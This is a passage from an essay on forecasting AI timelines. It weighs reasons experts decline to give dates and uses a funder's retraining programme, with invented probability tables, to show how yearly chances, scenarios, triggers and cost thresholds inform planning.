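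They argue that there are no useful past cases of extinction from AI and no reliable theory of it, so forecasters must rely on judgement, and their judgements differ enormously. After months of debate in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the AI experts' median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3%, but a quarter of them said 12% or more and a quarter said 0.25% or less. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%.

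Narayanan and Kapoor add that track records can't show whom to believe. They imagine one forecaster who always states the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. By their calculation, it would take about a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure the first would have the better Brier score. That number is so large partly because they assume the two forecast different events. If both forecast the same events, differences in luck mostly cancel out and about 80,000 forecasts are enough, though no person makes that many.

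The objection that track records can't settle questions about very rare events doesn't apply to timelines, because the funder's question is about a probability near the middle of the scale. If one forecaster states true probabilities of around 60% and another is always 20 percentage points too high, about 70 forecasts of the same independent events will usually show which is better. But hardly any ten-year forecasts about AI have come due. The objection that forecasters lack good past cases and reliable theory also largely applies to timelines.

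Some philosophers conclude that people with such poor evidence should have imprecise beliefs. Suppose the third expert tries to name a median and can't find a reason to favor 2033 over 2035, or the reverse. He can reject 2060, because AI has been improving too quickly. On this view, he should report every median he can't rule out instead of picking one arbitrarily. He might also give a 35% to 75% chance that AI will be able to do most remote work by the end of 2036, without treating any number in that range as his best guess.

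An imprecise belief is different from a wide forecast. The funder's second expert gave an 80% interval of 2028 to 2066, but he could still have an exact median and an exact chance for 2036. An expert with an imprecise belief says his evidence doesn't support exact figures.

His answer may still be enough for her. If the programme is worth running as long as the chance of AI arriving by 2036 is below 80%, she can go ahead, because his whole range is below 80%. If the limit is 50%, his range doesn't settle the question, because it includes values on both sides. She must still decide, and either way she will be acting as if the chance were on one side of 50%.

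The philosopher Adam Elga argued in 2010 that imprecise beliefs can also make people turn down free money. Suppose someone offers the expert two bets, one after the other. The first pays him $15 if AI has not arrived by the end of 2036 and costs him $10 if it has. The second pays $15 if it has arrived and costs $10 if it hasn't. He gains $5 by taking both, whatever happens. But if the chance of arrival is 75%, the first bet loses $3.75 on average, and if it is 35%, the second loses $1.25. The usual rules for imprecise beliefs therefore allow him to refuse each bet. Defenders reply that anyone who knows both bets are coming will take them together. That seems right, but a funder often faces decisions one at a time and may not know what the next one will be.

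An imprecise forecast is also hard to score. If AI does most remote work by the end of 2036, the Brier score for a forecast of 35% to 75% is anything from 0.06 to 0.42. The expert would have to accept a range of scores or choose a single number. That seems acceptable for the sake of being honest about weak evidence, provided that the range is as narrow as the evidence allows. Unlike a refusal, a range of 35% to 75% gives the funder a reason not to plan as if AI certainly will, or certainly won't, do most remote work by 2036.

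### Forecasts that change the outcome

An expert may decline to give a forecast because it could affect what happens. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford called the idea of getting useful energy from atoms "moonshine". Leo Szilard read about the speech in a newspaper, was annoyed by it, and soon afterwards thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Moore's forecast, by contrast, helped to make itself come true, because chip companies used it to plan their research. Sarma and colleagues include this effect among the limitations of AI forecasting. Yudkowsky jokes that a conference panel knew Demis Hassabis, who was present, would have DeepMind achieve any feat they named that was not quite impossible.

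Such effects don't make accurate forecasts impossible. Herbert Simon, the early AI forecaster, showed this for election forecasts in 1954. Suppose that with no forecast at all, or a forecast of 0%, AI would have a 70% chance of doing most remote work by 2036. A higher forecast leads governments to restrict it, and a forecast of 100% would bring the real chance down to 50%. If the response is steady in between, the chance after the expert publishes a forecast *p* is

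0.7 − 0.2*p*

The forecaster needs a number that will equal the chance of the event after people react to his forecast. Solving *p* = 0.7 − 0.2*p* gives 58%, so if he publishes 58%, the reaction brings the chance to 58%. Simon showed that at least one such number always exists, as long as a small change in the forecast never causes a sudden jump in the outcome.

More than one forecast may be accurate, because publishing a forecast can change the outcome. A low forecast might discourage so much investment that AI has only a 20% chance of arriving by the forecast date, while a high one might start a race that raises the chance to 80%. Accuracy would then give the expert no reason to publish one over the other. Publishing either would help bring about the future it predicts, and the expert might reasonably decline to do that.

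This is a serious concern for someone whose forecasts move investors or governments. But the expert's private answer to one funder of a retraining programme will not affect how quickly AI develops. Even a famous forecaster still has influence when saying nothing, because the audience is left to other people, who may be less careful.

### The fear that readers will misuse a number

Russell's wariness comes partly from experience. In *Human Compatible* (2019) he describes a meeting at Davos in 2015 where someone asked him when superhuman AI would arrive. He said, off the record, that it would probably arrive within his children's lifetime. Within hours a newspaper ran an article on his remarks with a headline about sociopathic robots overrunning the human race within a generation.

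Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments basing AI policy on forecasters' probabilities, partly on grounds of legitimacy. They argue that a government that limits what people may do, for example by restricting the release of AI models, owes them a justification they can examine, and that a forecaster's hunch expressed as a percentage doesn't provide one. A probability has no authority of its own, they write. If two people announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, everyone would ask for the evidence, but Narayanan and Kapoor think people in AI policy have forgotten to ask for it.

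Yudkowsky has made a similar complaint about the title of AI 2027. He thought the title would make its writers lose credibility when 2027 came, although they had meant the year only as the most likely one.

Forecasts do get misused, but leaving out the numbers doesn't prevent it. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, American military chiefs told President Kennedy that the plan had a "fair chance" of success. The officer who wrote the phrase later said he had meant odds of three to one against, but Kennedy's staff seem to have taken it as encouragement. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor by a product manager at Metaculus, argues that probabilities make people accountable because others can later see who was right. The writer works for a company that hosts forecasts, but the point is sound. A newspaper can exaggerate "in my children's lifetime" as easily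 as 60%, and nobody can score the phrase for accuracy afterwards.

Readers can also misinterpret a refusal to forecast. Yudkowsky and Soares warn that not knowing when AI will arrive is different from knowing that it is far away. A funder who hears that nobody can predict 2036 may well plan as if AI will barely change, which is itself a poor forecast.

### Plans that do not depend on the date

Some people who work on AI policy decline to forecast AI timelines because they think the most useful actions, such as testing AI systems properly or training officials to understand them, are worth taking whether AGI is five years away or twenty-five. Russell's best-known comparison supports this view. If astronomers saw an alien spaceship that would land in thirty years, people would start preparing today and would hardly need to settle whether it was thirty years away or twenty.

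Knowing roughly what is coming may also help less than expected. Some policy staff at OpenAI were confident that AI would become much better at writing and making images between 2020 and 2022. According to one participant, this did little to help them prepare, because they could not examine particular risks until the systems existed.

The argument is strongest for cheap actions that are useful in any case, and weaker when money is limited and the options bring benefits at different times. If a safeguard helps only when AGI arrives within ten years, doubling the probability of that doubles the safeguard's expected value, which may decide whether it is worth funding. A project that needs thirty years to have any effect loses at least half its value for someone who expects AGI in twenty years and thinks AGI will make the project pointless.

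Retraining depends on dates in the same way. A trainee who starts a four-year degree in January 2027 finishes at the end of 2030. In the invented table, there is a 35% chance that AI can do most remote work by then, before she has earned anything from the degree. A six-month course would finish in mid-2027, when the chance is less than 5%. Sarma and colleagues say that workforce policy can respond to changes in the job market as they appear, instead of relying on forecasts. The funder can do that with six-month courses by changing what she offers each year, but not for people who are halfway through a degree.

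The third expert should find out what she is choosing between before he says that dates don't matter. Dates may be irrelevant to her decision to begin the programme but still affect how long its courses should be.

### Forecasts implied by what people do

A common objection to all these reasons is that people who decline to forecast still act, and their actions imply a forecast. The dispute over Yudkowsky's own record shows how far this objection applies.

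Yudkowsky spent years criticising Ajeya Cotra's estimate that transformative AI would arrive around 2050. By his account, he told her that neither of them knew the date and that her premises were clearly false, and he said her dates were too late only when pressed. He thinks it is better to say you don't know than to publish a model built on bad assumptions.

Yudkowsky's critics reply that he was forecasting all along. He had bet that the world would end by 2030 and had publicly questioned whether young children would live to reach kindergarten. He attacked forecasts of 2050 far more often than very early ones, and he treated people who believed in 2050 as fools, which would be unfair if AGI arrived in 2040. One critic thinks this implies a median of 2028 to 2030 for AI that could destroy humanity, and argues that if such AI arrives after 2037, Cotra's published forecast will have been better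 than Yudkowsky's unstated one.

The bet is the easiest of these to convert into a probability. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI had not wiped out humanity by 1 January 2030. Someone who can earn 3% a year above inflation would turn $100 into $147 over those 13 years. For that person, the bet is worth taking purely as a loan only if they see at least a 27% chance of never having to repay it. But Yudkowsky said he hoped to make use of Caplan's record of winning bets, so he may not have accepted it for the money.

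More generally, a decision can show that someone's probability is above or below a threshold without showing what the probability is. Somebody who buys fire insurance thinks the risk is high enough to justify the premium, but he might put it at 1% or 10%. Similarly, if the funder's programme is worthwhile as long as AI's chance of arriving by 2036 is below 70%, an expert who advises her to go ahead implies only that he thinks the chance is below 70%. He can believe that without having a precise estimate. The objection shows that people who act must have some view of the future, but not that they have a hidden median date.

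Yudkowsky's case does show the drawbacks of declining to give a forecast. In 2022 Cotra gave transformative AI a 35% chance by 2036, and in that year anyone will be able to calculate her Brier score, 0.42 if it has arrived and 0.12 if it hasn't. Yudkowsky's critics have to reconstruct his forecast from posts and a bet, and he can reject each reconstruction. If he was right to expect AI earlier than Cotra did, he will also find it hard to prove how right he was. Planners would have gained something at the time if Yudkowsky, a well-known sceptic of late dates, had given odds on an earlier one. According to *If Anyone Builds It*, Metaculus put the first general AI in 2049 when forecasting in 2021, and within two years its forecast had moved to 2033.

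### Is the limit in the forecasters or in the world?

Much better forecasters would weaken some of the reasons for declining, but not all of them, because parts of the future may depend on chance events that no intelligence could foresee. Whether greater skill would help is easier to test now that AI forecasters rival the best people.

Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* sets out both sides of whether forecasting can get much better. Daniel Reeves, who co-wrote a 2010 study of prediction markets, suspects that people are already near the limit of forecasting accuracy. In his study, the markets' errors were only 3% smaller than a simple statistical model's for American football and 6% smaller for film takings. If large numbers of people betting money can hardly improve on a simple model, perhaps most of the remaining error is due to chance. The post also quotes Narayanan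 and Kapoor, who expect that AI will not be able to do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, because of a high "irreducible error".

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, thinks there is about a 70% chance that AI will far surpass the best human forecasters. He points out that sports leagues make games hard to predict by limiting what teams can spend and giving weak teams the first choice of new players. On football games, the markets' Brier score was only 0.04 better than answering 50% every time. On Metaculus, where most of the questions Alexander considers are about world politics, professional forecasters were 0.13 better than that baseline. The limit on forecasting accuracy evidently depends on the subject, as it did in Tetlock's work on borders and nuclear weapons.

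Even so, Alexander expects only a modest improvement. He makes what he admits are three rough guesses at how good AI forecasters could become, based on earlier improvements in forecasting and on how far chess programs have surpassed people. On these guesses, if skilled people give a 50% chance to an event that will in fact happen, the best possible AI would give it 54% to 62% on average. If these guesses are about right for a question like the funder's, a far better forecaster would still leave her very uncertain.

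Alexander suggests, however, that AI and jobs may be an exception. Someone who fully understood AI and economics could work out whether current methods will keep improving and whether cheap AI would replace workers or make them more valuable. He thinks such a forecaster could know almost everything relevant to whether AI will take most human jobs by 2050, apart from odd events like an asteroid strike.

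That seems too optimistic. The date also depends on whether a war interrupts the supply of chips, who wins several elections, and what those governments decide to restrict. Alexander expects even the best possible forecaster to improve only modestly at predicting ordinary political events like these. They may matter less for 2050 than for 2036, because a delay of a few years could change the answer for 2036 but could be over by 2050. Forecasters' skill and the unpredictability of the world probably both limit how well the funder's question can be answered, and unpredictability accounts for more of the limit the closer the deadline is to the likely date of arrival.

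In July 2026 Alexander expected the contest between AI and human forecasters to give a good indication within a year and a decisive answer within two. But the contest will mostly cover short-range questions, and he has doubts about AI forecasts on unusual long-range ones. He asked two AI forecasters for the chance of a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI, and they gave 1% and 2.2%. He decided that this question was probably outside what they are good at, and noticed that he was rejecting their forecasts the first time they seriously conflicted with his views.

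Popper's argument also applies to an AI forecaster, however capable it is. If automating remote work still requires a new method, a forecaster that could describe the method in enough detail to predict when it would arrive would already have discovered it. The forecaster's developers could then start building immediately, which would make the forecast out of date.

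## Giving a long-range forecast, or planning without one

The funder has to commit to a programme that runs to 2036, even though no one can tell her much about that year. Many people are in her position. A student who starts a doctorate in 2027 will finish in the early 2030s and hopes to use it for decades. A power plant ordered today may not open until the mid-2030s. Sarma and colleagues point out that better unemployment insurance, and benefits that workers keep when they change jobs, take years of legislation and administration. A government that wants them in place by 2032 has to start before it knows whether it will need them.

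In the Forethought essay, Ord adds new organisations and research fields to the list. Neither of his two examples would have looked worthwhile to someone who counted only its first three years. When Ord met Allan Dafoe ten years ago, Dafoe was trying to found a field called AI governance, and Ord didn't know what he meant by it. The field now has hundreds of practitioners. In 2009 Ord co-founded Giving What We Can, which encourages people to give away part of their income, and more than 10,000 people have since joined.

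Deciding whether to start a long project depends on a forecast that covers at least the length of the project. Ord uses his own forecast to decide whether to write another book. He thinks a book takes about five years to have a substantial effect, and he gives transformative AI a 20% chance of arriving sooner than that, so the book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have. He guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it remains their best option about half the time once they allow for AI. But a writer who gives transformative AI a 50% chance of arriving within five years should halve the book's value, and might do better with a series of articles.

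### How far apart current forecasts are

Ord advises having broad timelines rather than short or long ones. In January 2025 Dario Amodei thought AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI, has a median of 2045 for the full automation of remote work. Both are well informed, and Ord argues that anyone confident in one of these views must think the other side is very unlikely to be seeing things more clearly. The experts' own forecasts are also broad. Those that Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil made in 2023 overlap a lot despite their different medians, and Ord thinks averaging the three would be a reasonable choice for a reader.

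Averaging works less well if the experts share their mistakes. Sarma and colleagues warn that forecasters and AI companies belong to the same social networks and have similar incentives, so an average of ten forecasts may reflect far fewer than ten independent opinions.

Two other sources give probabilities by date. Scott Alexander's *My AI Opinions*, published in Astral Codex Ten in June 2026, gives his own, and AI Digest's *Timeline of AI forecasts* collects figures from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold. The table lists these alongside the forecasts by Ord, Kokotajlo, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel and the AI 2027 team.

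| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Ord, 2026 | AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong, and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress | 10% within 3 years, 50% by 2038, 90% within 100 years |
| Kokotajlo, as Ord reports him | AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 10% by 2027, 50% by 2030, 90% some time after 2050 |
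| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, spring 2026 | Most panelists agree that AI on sale outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | If it happens before 2100: 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050, 75% by 2065 |
| The institute's superforecasters, spring 2026 | The same | If it happens before 2100: 50% by 2047 |
| Alexander, June 2026 | AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034, 75% by 2045 |
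| AI Digest, June 2026 | "AGI" | 32% before 2028, 55% before 2030, 72% before 2035, 83% before 2045 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI that can automate all white-collar work, if nobody deliberately slows development | 35–65% before 2028 |

These forecasts of AGI by the end of 2036, the year the funder cares about, range from under 20% to 75%. The low figure is from the institute's experts, after allowing for the chance that AGI never arrives this century, and the high one is from AI Digest's page. Alexander's figures imply about 55%. Small differences mean little, because the sites have a separate question for each year and the answers can conflict. AI Digest lists an 80% chance of AGI before 2039 but 78% before 2040, although the chance can't fall as the deadline gets later.

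Different definitions explain part of the spread, and the funder can see how much they matter from Alexander's forecast alone. He separates the date when AI could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs from the date when it does half of them. He gives a 25% chance that the gap is under three years and a 50% chance that it is under ten, since personal computers took about 20 years to spread to most jobs after they became invaluable. If the length of the gap doesn't depend on when AI becomes capable, his figures give only about a 20% chance that AI will be doing half of knowledge-work jobs by the end of 2036.

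AI could also change society a great deal without meeting a strict definition of AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute asked the same panel to compare AI's effects by 2040 with those of earlier technologies. On average, the panel's experts gave a 70% chance that AI would matter at least as much as electricity, although their median forecasts imply only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039.

The dates of the forecasts also matter, because the institute's panel answered in April and May, before METR reported that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. Todd found that superforecasters had underestimated recent progress more than AI experts had, which is a reason to expect AGI somewhat earlier than the panel does. However, Naam's data from real work suggest that AI performs much worse there than its test scores imply. The forecasters who follow AI most closely still disagree after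 seeing METR's report. Lifland and colleagues think AI that can replace a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027. The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance a little below 50% and worries that people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the normal expectation.

### Building a forecast from yearly chances

Suppose the funder's third expert, who had declined to give a date, agrees to give probabilities instead. He first writes down the event he is forecasting: an AI product on general sale can do at least half of the work that people did remotely in 2026, as well as a typical worker and at no greater cost.

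The forecaster also has to say whether the forecast allows for governments or companies slowing AI down. The AI 2027 team left this unclear for more than a year, and some of its members were assuming that nobody would. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project announced that its forecasts would describe what happens if AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. The funder has to adjust such a forecast for the chance of a slowdown. If it gives a 50% chance by 2036, and there is a 20% chance of a slowdown that delays AI beyond that year, the overall chance is 80% of 50%, or 40%. A government considering a slowdown needs both the 50% and the 40%. Sarma and colleagues think officials have made little use of forecasts partly because they can't tell from a single probability what difference their own decisions would make.

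Next, the expert estimates the chance that the event happens in each year if it hasn't happened yet. Allowing for slowdowns, he chooses 15% a year from 2027 to 2030, when spending on computing power is still growing very fast, and 5% a year afterwards. Four years at 15% leave a 52% chance that the event hasn't happened by the end of 2030, and so a 48% chance that it has. Another year at 5% raises the total to just over 50%, which puts the median in 2031.

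He is not sure of either rate, so he tries others. If he trusts Naam's data more than METR's tests, he might lower the first rate to 8%. If he suspects that AI will need a new idea once computing power stops growing so fast, he might lower the second to 2%.

| Yearly chance, 2027–2030 | Yearly chance afterwards | By end of 2030 | By end of 2036 | By end of 2066 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
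| 15% | 5% | 48% | 62% | 92% | 2031 |
| 15% | 2% | 48% | 54% | 75% | 2033 |
| 8% | 5% | 28% | 47% | 89% | 2037–38 |
| 8% | 2% | 28% | 37% | 65% | 2048 |

Lowering the first rate from 15% to 8% cuts the chance by 2030 from 48% to 28% and moves the median by more than six years. Few people could confidently say that the yearly chance is 15% rather than 8%, and waiting won't quickly settle which is right. If the expert thinks the two rates equally likely and the event hasn't happened by the end of 2028, he should still give the higher rate a 46% chance of being correct. Two experts with medians of 2031 and 2038 may therefore disagree very little about the yearly chance.

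If the expert finds all four rows equally plausible, he can average the probabilities in each column. That gives 38% by the end of 2030, 50% by the end of 2036 and 80% by the end of 2066. His 80% interval runs from 2027 to about 2093, a span of more than 60 years, although none of his yearly rates is extreme.

He should give the funder a few of these probabilities with their dates. He could tell her that AI has about a one in five chance of reaching this level by the end of 2028, one in two by the end of 2036, and four in five by the end of 2066. He could also divide the forecast into the periods she plans in. Ord divides Kokotajlo's forecast by American presidential term, with a 28% chance of arrival in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later. Under the expert's average, the chance of arrival is 38% in the first four years of the funder's programme, 12%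 in the remaining six and 50% after it ends. She would have found it hard to guess from a median of early 2037 that arrival is least likely in the last six years of the programme.

### Medians read as promises, and tails that are too thin

If an expert gives only a median, people will probably remember it as a promise. Ord observes that most people treat a named year as the date after which they can complain that nothing has happened, though forecasters may hope readers will take it as the middle of a range.

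AI 2027 shows how easily this happens, even to forecasters who publish their uncertainty. When the scenario came out in April 2025, Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explained that Kokotajlo's median was already 2028. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) correctly reported that the writers had thought AGI plausible by 2027, but in the next paragraph called 2027 "that prophesied AGI moment". The AI Futures Project lists articles in The Guardian, Inc and the Daily Mirror that implied its writers had been confident about the year. The scenario mentions its uncertainty several times, and the writers have since added a paragraph about it to the foreword, but far more people will have seen the title than read those passages.

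Ord expects critics to dismiss the group's ideas if 2027 passes quietly. The group has since revised its dates, and it now thinks some of the milestones will probably arrive in 2027 after all. Even if they do, it would still be a mistake to read the original forecast as a promise, because a forecaster who gives an event a 27% chance by a certain year hasn't promised that it will happen.

The opposite mistake is a thin tail, which means leaving too little probability for very late arrival. It is harder to notice because hardly anyone asks about such late dates. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project's model, with Brendan Halstead's settings, gave a 70% chance that AI would replace a company's programmers by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. Halstead thought this was too confident, since the model might be missing something, and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%. This almost doubled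 the chance of a wait beyond January 2035, from just over 10% to 20%.

Alexander keeps a quarter of his probability for dates after 2045. He says this is partly in case he is wrong about everything, and partly because some smart people think AI will develop that slowly. Allowing for this is reasonable, but nobody has a good method for deciding how much to allow. In the invented forecast, the chance of a wait beyond 2066 is 8% if the expert uses a rate of 5% for the later years and 25% if he uses 2%, and he has almost no evidence about AI progress in the 2050s to help him choose. If he averaged the rates in the table instead of the probabilities, he would also make late dates look less likely. His 80% interval would end in 2081 instead of 2093, because averaging the rates ignores the possibility that both low rates are right.

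Forecasts can also give too little probability to early dates. Kokotajlo, who was known for expecting AI soon, had given less than a 4% chance to the speed-up that METR's November report implied. A forecaster who tries to seem cautious by adding probability only to late dates may just be moving the whole forecast later.

### Plans for several futures

The funder may not trust any of these probabilities enough to plan around them. Sarma and colleagues suggest treating forecasts as a source of scenarios. Military planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is, because it is plausible, its effects would be severe, and preparing takes a long time. She could likewise write three scenarios, in which AI starts doing most remote work by 2030, between 2031 and 2036, or after her programme ends.

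The scenarios should differ in more than the date. Ord points out that if transformative AI arrives in 2028, the American president and the leading companies will probably be the same as now. By 2035 there may have been two more presidential elections, an AI investment bubble may have burst, China may have built its own chip industry, and unemployment may have reached double digits. A retraining plan that depends on one minister's goodwill or a partnership with one AI company could work well in the early scenario and be useless in the late one, even if AI doesn't affect the trainees' jobs until 2036.

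She can then compare her options in each scenario. The table gives invented net benefits, in millions of dollars, for three versions of the programme.

| Programme | AI by end of 2030 | AI in 2031–2036 | AI after 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote jobs only | −6 | 4 | 12 |
| Mixed, with the option to switch courses | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| In-person jobs only | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The mixed programme falls at most $3 million short of the best choice, compared with $7 million for the in-person programme and $11 million for the remote one. Sarma and colleagues recommend looking for options like this, which do reasonably well in many futures even if they aren't the best in any one of them. The mixed programme also has the highest expected benefit under all four of the expert's combinations of yearly rates, so she doesn't need to decide which combination is right.

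A plan can be called robust only for the range of futures considered, and some other forecasts would change her choice. The remote-only programme does better if the chance that AI arrives by the end of 2030 is below about 20%. The median forecasts of the Forecasting Research Institute's experts imply only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. AGI is harder to achieve than AI that can do most remote work, but if the funder used the experts' AGI dates anyway, she would train everyone for remote jobs.

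The $3 million figure for the early scenario may also be too optimistic. Sarma and colleagues warn that if AI automates office work very quickly, comparable new jobs may not appear in time for anyone to retrain for them. The mixed programme would then fail along with the others, and trainees would need income support instead.

Zvi applies a similar test to plans for dealing with AI's risks. He thinks a plan is bad if it needs more time than an arrival in 2027 would allow, and also bad if it relies entirely on that date and has no fallback. He knows of no plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if someone built it in 2027. When a plan can't cover every date, Ord recommends that governments give early arrival somewhat more weight than its probability suggests, because the world would be least prepared then. He is less sure that people who already work on AI's risks should do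 the same, since many of them may already be betting on an early date rather than hedging.

### Triggers, and why they may come too late

The funder could also start with a plan for slow change and decide in advance what evidence would make her review it. Sarma and colleagues give two examples: AI completing several-week software projects without help, and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. They think planners should revise the assumptions behind their later timelines if either happens.

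Both may happen soon. According to METR's November figures, the best models can complete tasks one working week long about half the time. If that length doubles three times a year, it would reach two weeks in about April 2027. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, though leading work is not quite the same as automating it. A trigger that looked distant when Sarma and colleagues wrote their review in early 2026 may need a response within a year or so.

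Sarma and colleagues are wary of attaching automatic responses to triggers. AI has passed professional examinations and mastered tests that were meant to last for years, and no single result changed policy much. People disagree about what a result means, and the right response depends on circumstances nobody could have foreseen. They therefore recommend using triggers to organise regular reviews rather than as commitments to act. However, a review can turn into an argument about whether the trigger has been reached.

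Anthropic, for example, chose as its trigger the point at which its AI speeds up research enough to fit two years of progress into one. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the company planned to have made its AI harder to steal by then, and to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development. In August 2026 Anthropic said it did not believe its models had reached that point. METR's November report then estimated that progress had roughly doubled in speed, with a wide margin of error. thezvi quotes Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, as saying that Anthropic seems to have reached the trigger already. Lifland and colleagues attribute a speedup of only 1.7 times to AI itself, which would leave the company short of the trigger.

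It took about a year for anyone outside Anthropic to measure the faster progress, and METR needed internal data to do it, including the scores of unreleased models. The funder won't get such access and would have to rely on older, less complete evidence.

She can work out how early her own trigger needs to be. If she would take a year to notice a change and agree on a response, another year to redesign her courses, and six months to teach the first of them, she needs two and a half years' warning. At three doublings a year, the length of task AI can complete would grow about 180-fold in that time. Her trigger therefore has to be set at 1/180 of the task length that would put her trainees out of work. If a time horizon of one working year is enough for most remote work, the trigger should have been about 11 hours, which the best models have already passed. If the job needs a time horizon a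 thousand times longer, she has until about autumn 2029.

For workforce policy, Sarma and colleagues prefer economic triggers, such as falling wages or job losses. These are much better evidence than test scores that AI is affecting work, but they appear later, when people have already lost their jobs. Sarma and colleagues accept that governments must therefore build the means to respond before these triggers appear, and that many of the preparations they recommend will not be ready in time if the shortest timelines are right.

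More frequent reviews would help a little. Sarma and colleagues think annual assessments will be too slow if AI transforms society in the late 2020s. In the first three months of 2026, Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder moved forward by more than a year, and the AI Futures Project now plans to update its forecasts every quarter. A funder who reviewed her plan each December would not have seen three of that group's revisions this year until the end of the year. But quarterly reviews would only help her notice a change sooner, and her courses would still take a year to redesign.

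### When 28% and 48% lead to the same choice

Since a trigger may come too late, the funder has to decide whether to make some preparations now. Ord illustrates a common mistake with a mayor who hears that the volcano next to the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year. Because the experts also find it credible that the volcano won't erupt, the mayor carries on as if it won't.

A simple rule helps to avoid this. Suppose that for $1 million the funder can design her courses so that trainees can switch subjects halfway through, and that this would prevent a loss of $10 million if AI takes over remote work by the end of 2030. If the chance of that is *p*, the preparation saves 10*p* million dollars on average, and it is worth paying for if

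10*p* > 1

The preparation is worth its cost if the chance by 2030 is above 10%. With a yearly chance of 15%, the expert's forecast for 2030 is 48%, and the preparation gains her $3.8 million on average after its cost. With a yearly chance of 8%, the forecast is 28% and the gain is $1.8 million. She should pay for it in both cases, so finding out which forecast is better won't change her decision.

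The rule depends on an honest estimate of the loss. Someone who claims that a disaster would cost ten thousand times as much as preparing for it can justify the preparation at a 0.01% chance, and could say the same about a hundred other disasters. Sarma and colleagues warn that people can defend almost any precaution this way. The harm from excessive caution is also easy to overlook. It diverts money from present dangers, and badly designed rules can prevent useful inventions that nobody can count. The funder should compare the flexible courses with the best other use of $1 million, as well as with doing nothing.

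The forecast matters again when the threshold falls between the two figures she is unsure about. If the flexible courses cost $4 million, the threshold is 40%, so she should pay at 48% and refuse at 28%. The threshold also rises if the preparation works only partly. If the courses cost $1 million but prevent only half the loss, it is 20%, which both forecasts still exceed. A more careful forecast is worth getting mainly when the result could fall on either side of the threshold.

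The date matters most for preparations that take a long time. Suppose she could instead build a reserve fund that will not be ready until the end of 2030 and would save her $10 million only if AI arrives between 2031 and 2036. If the yearly chance of arrival until 2030 is 15%, the chance that AI arrives between 2031 and 2036 is 14%, because it may well have come already. If the yearly chance is 8%, the chance for those later years is 19%. If the fund costs $1.6 million, she should build it only if she believes the slower forecast. Otherwise, she should put the money into something that will be ready sooner.
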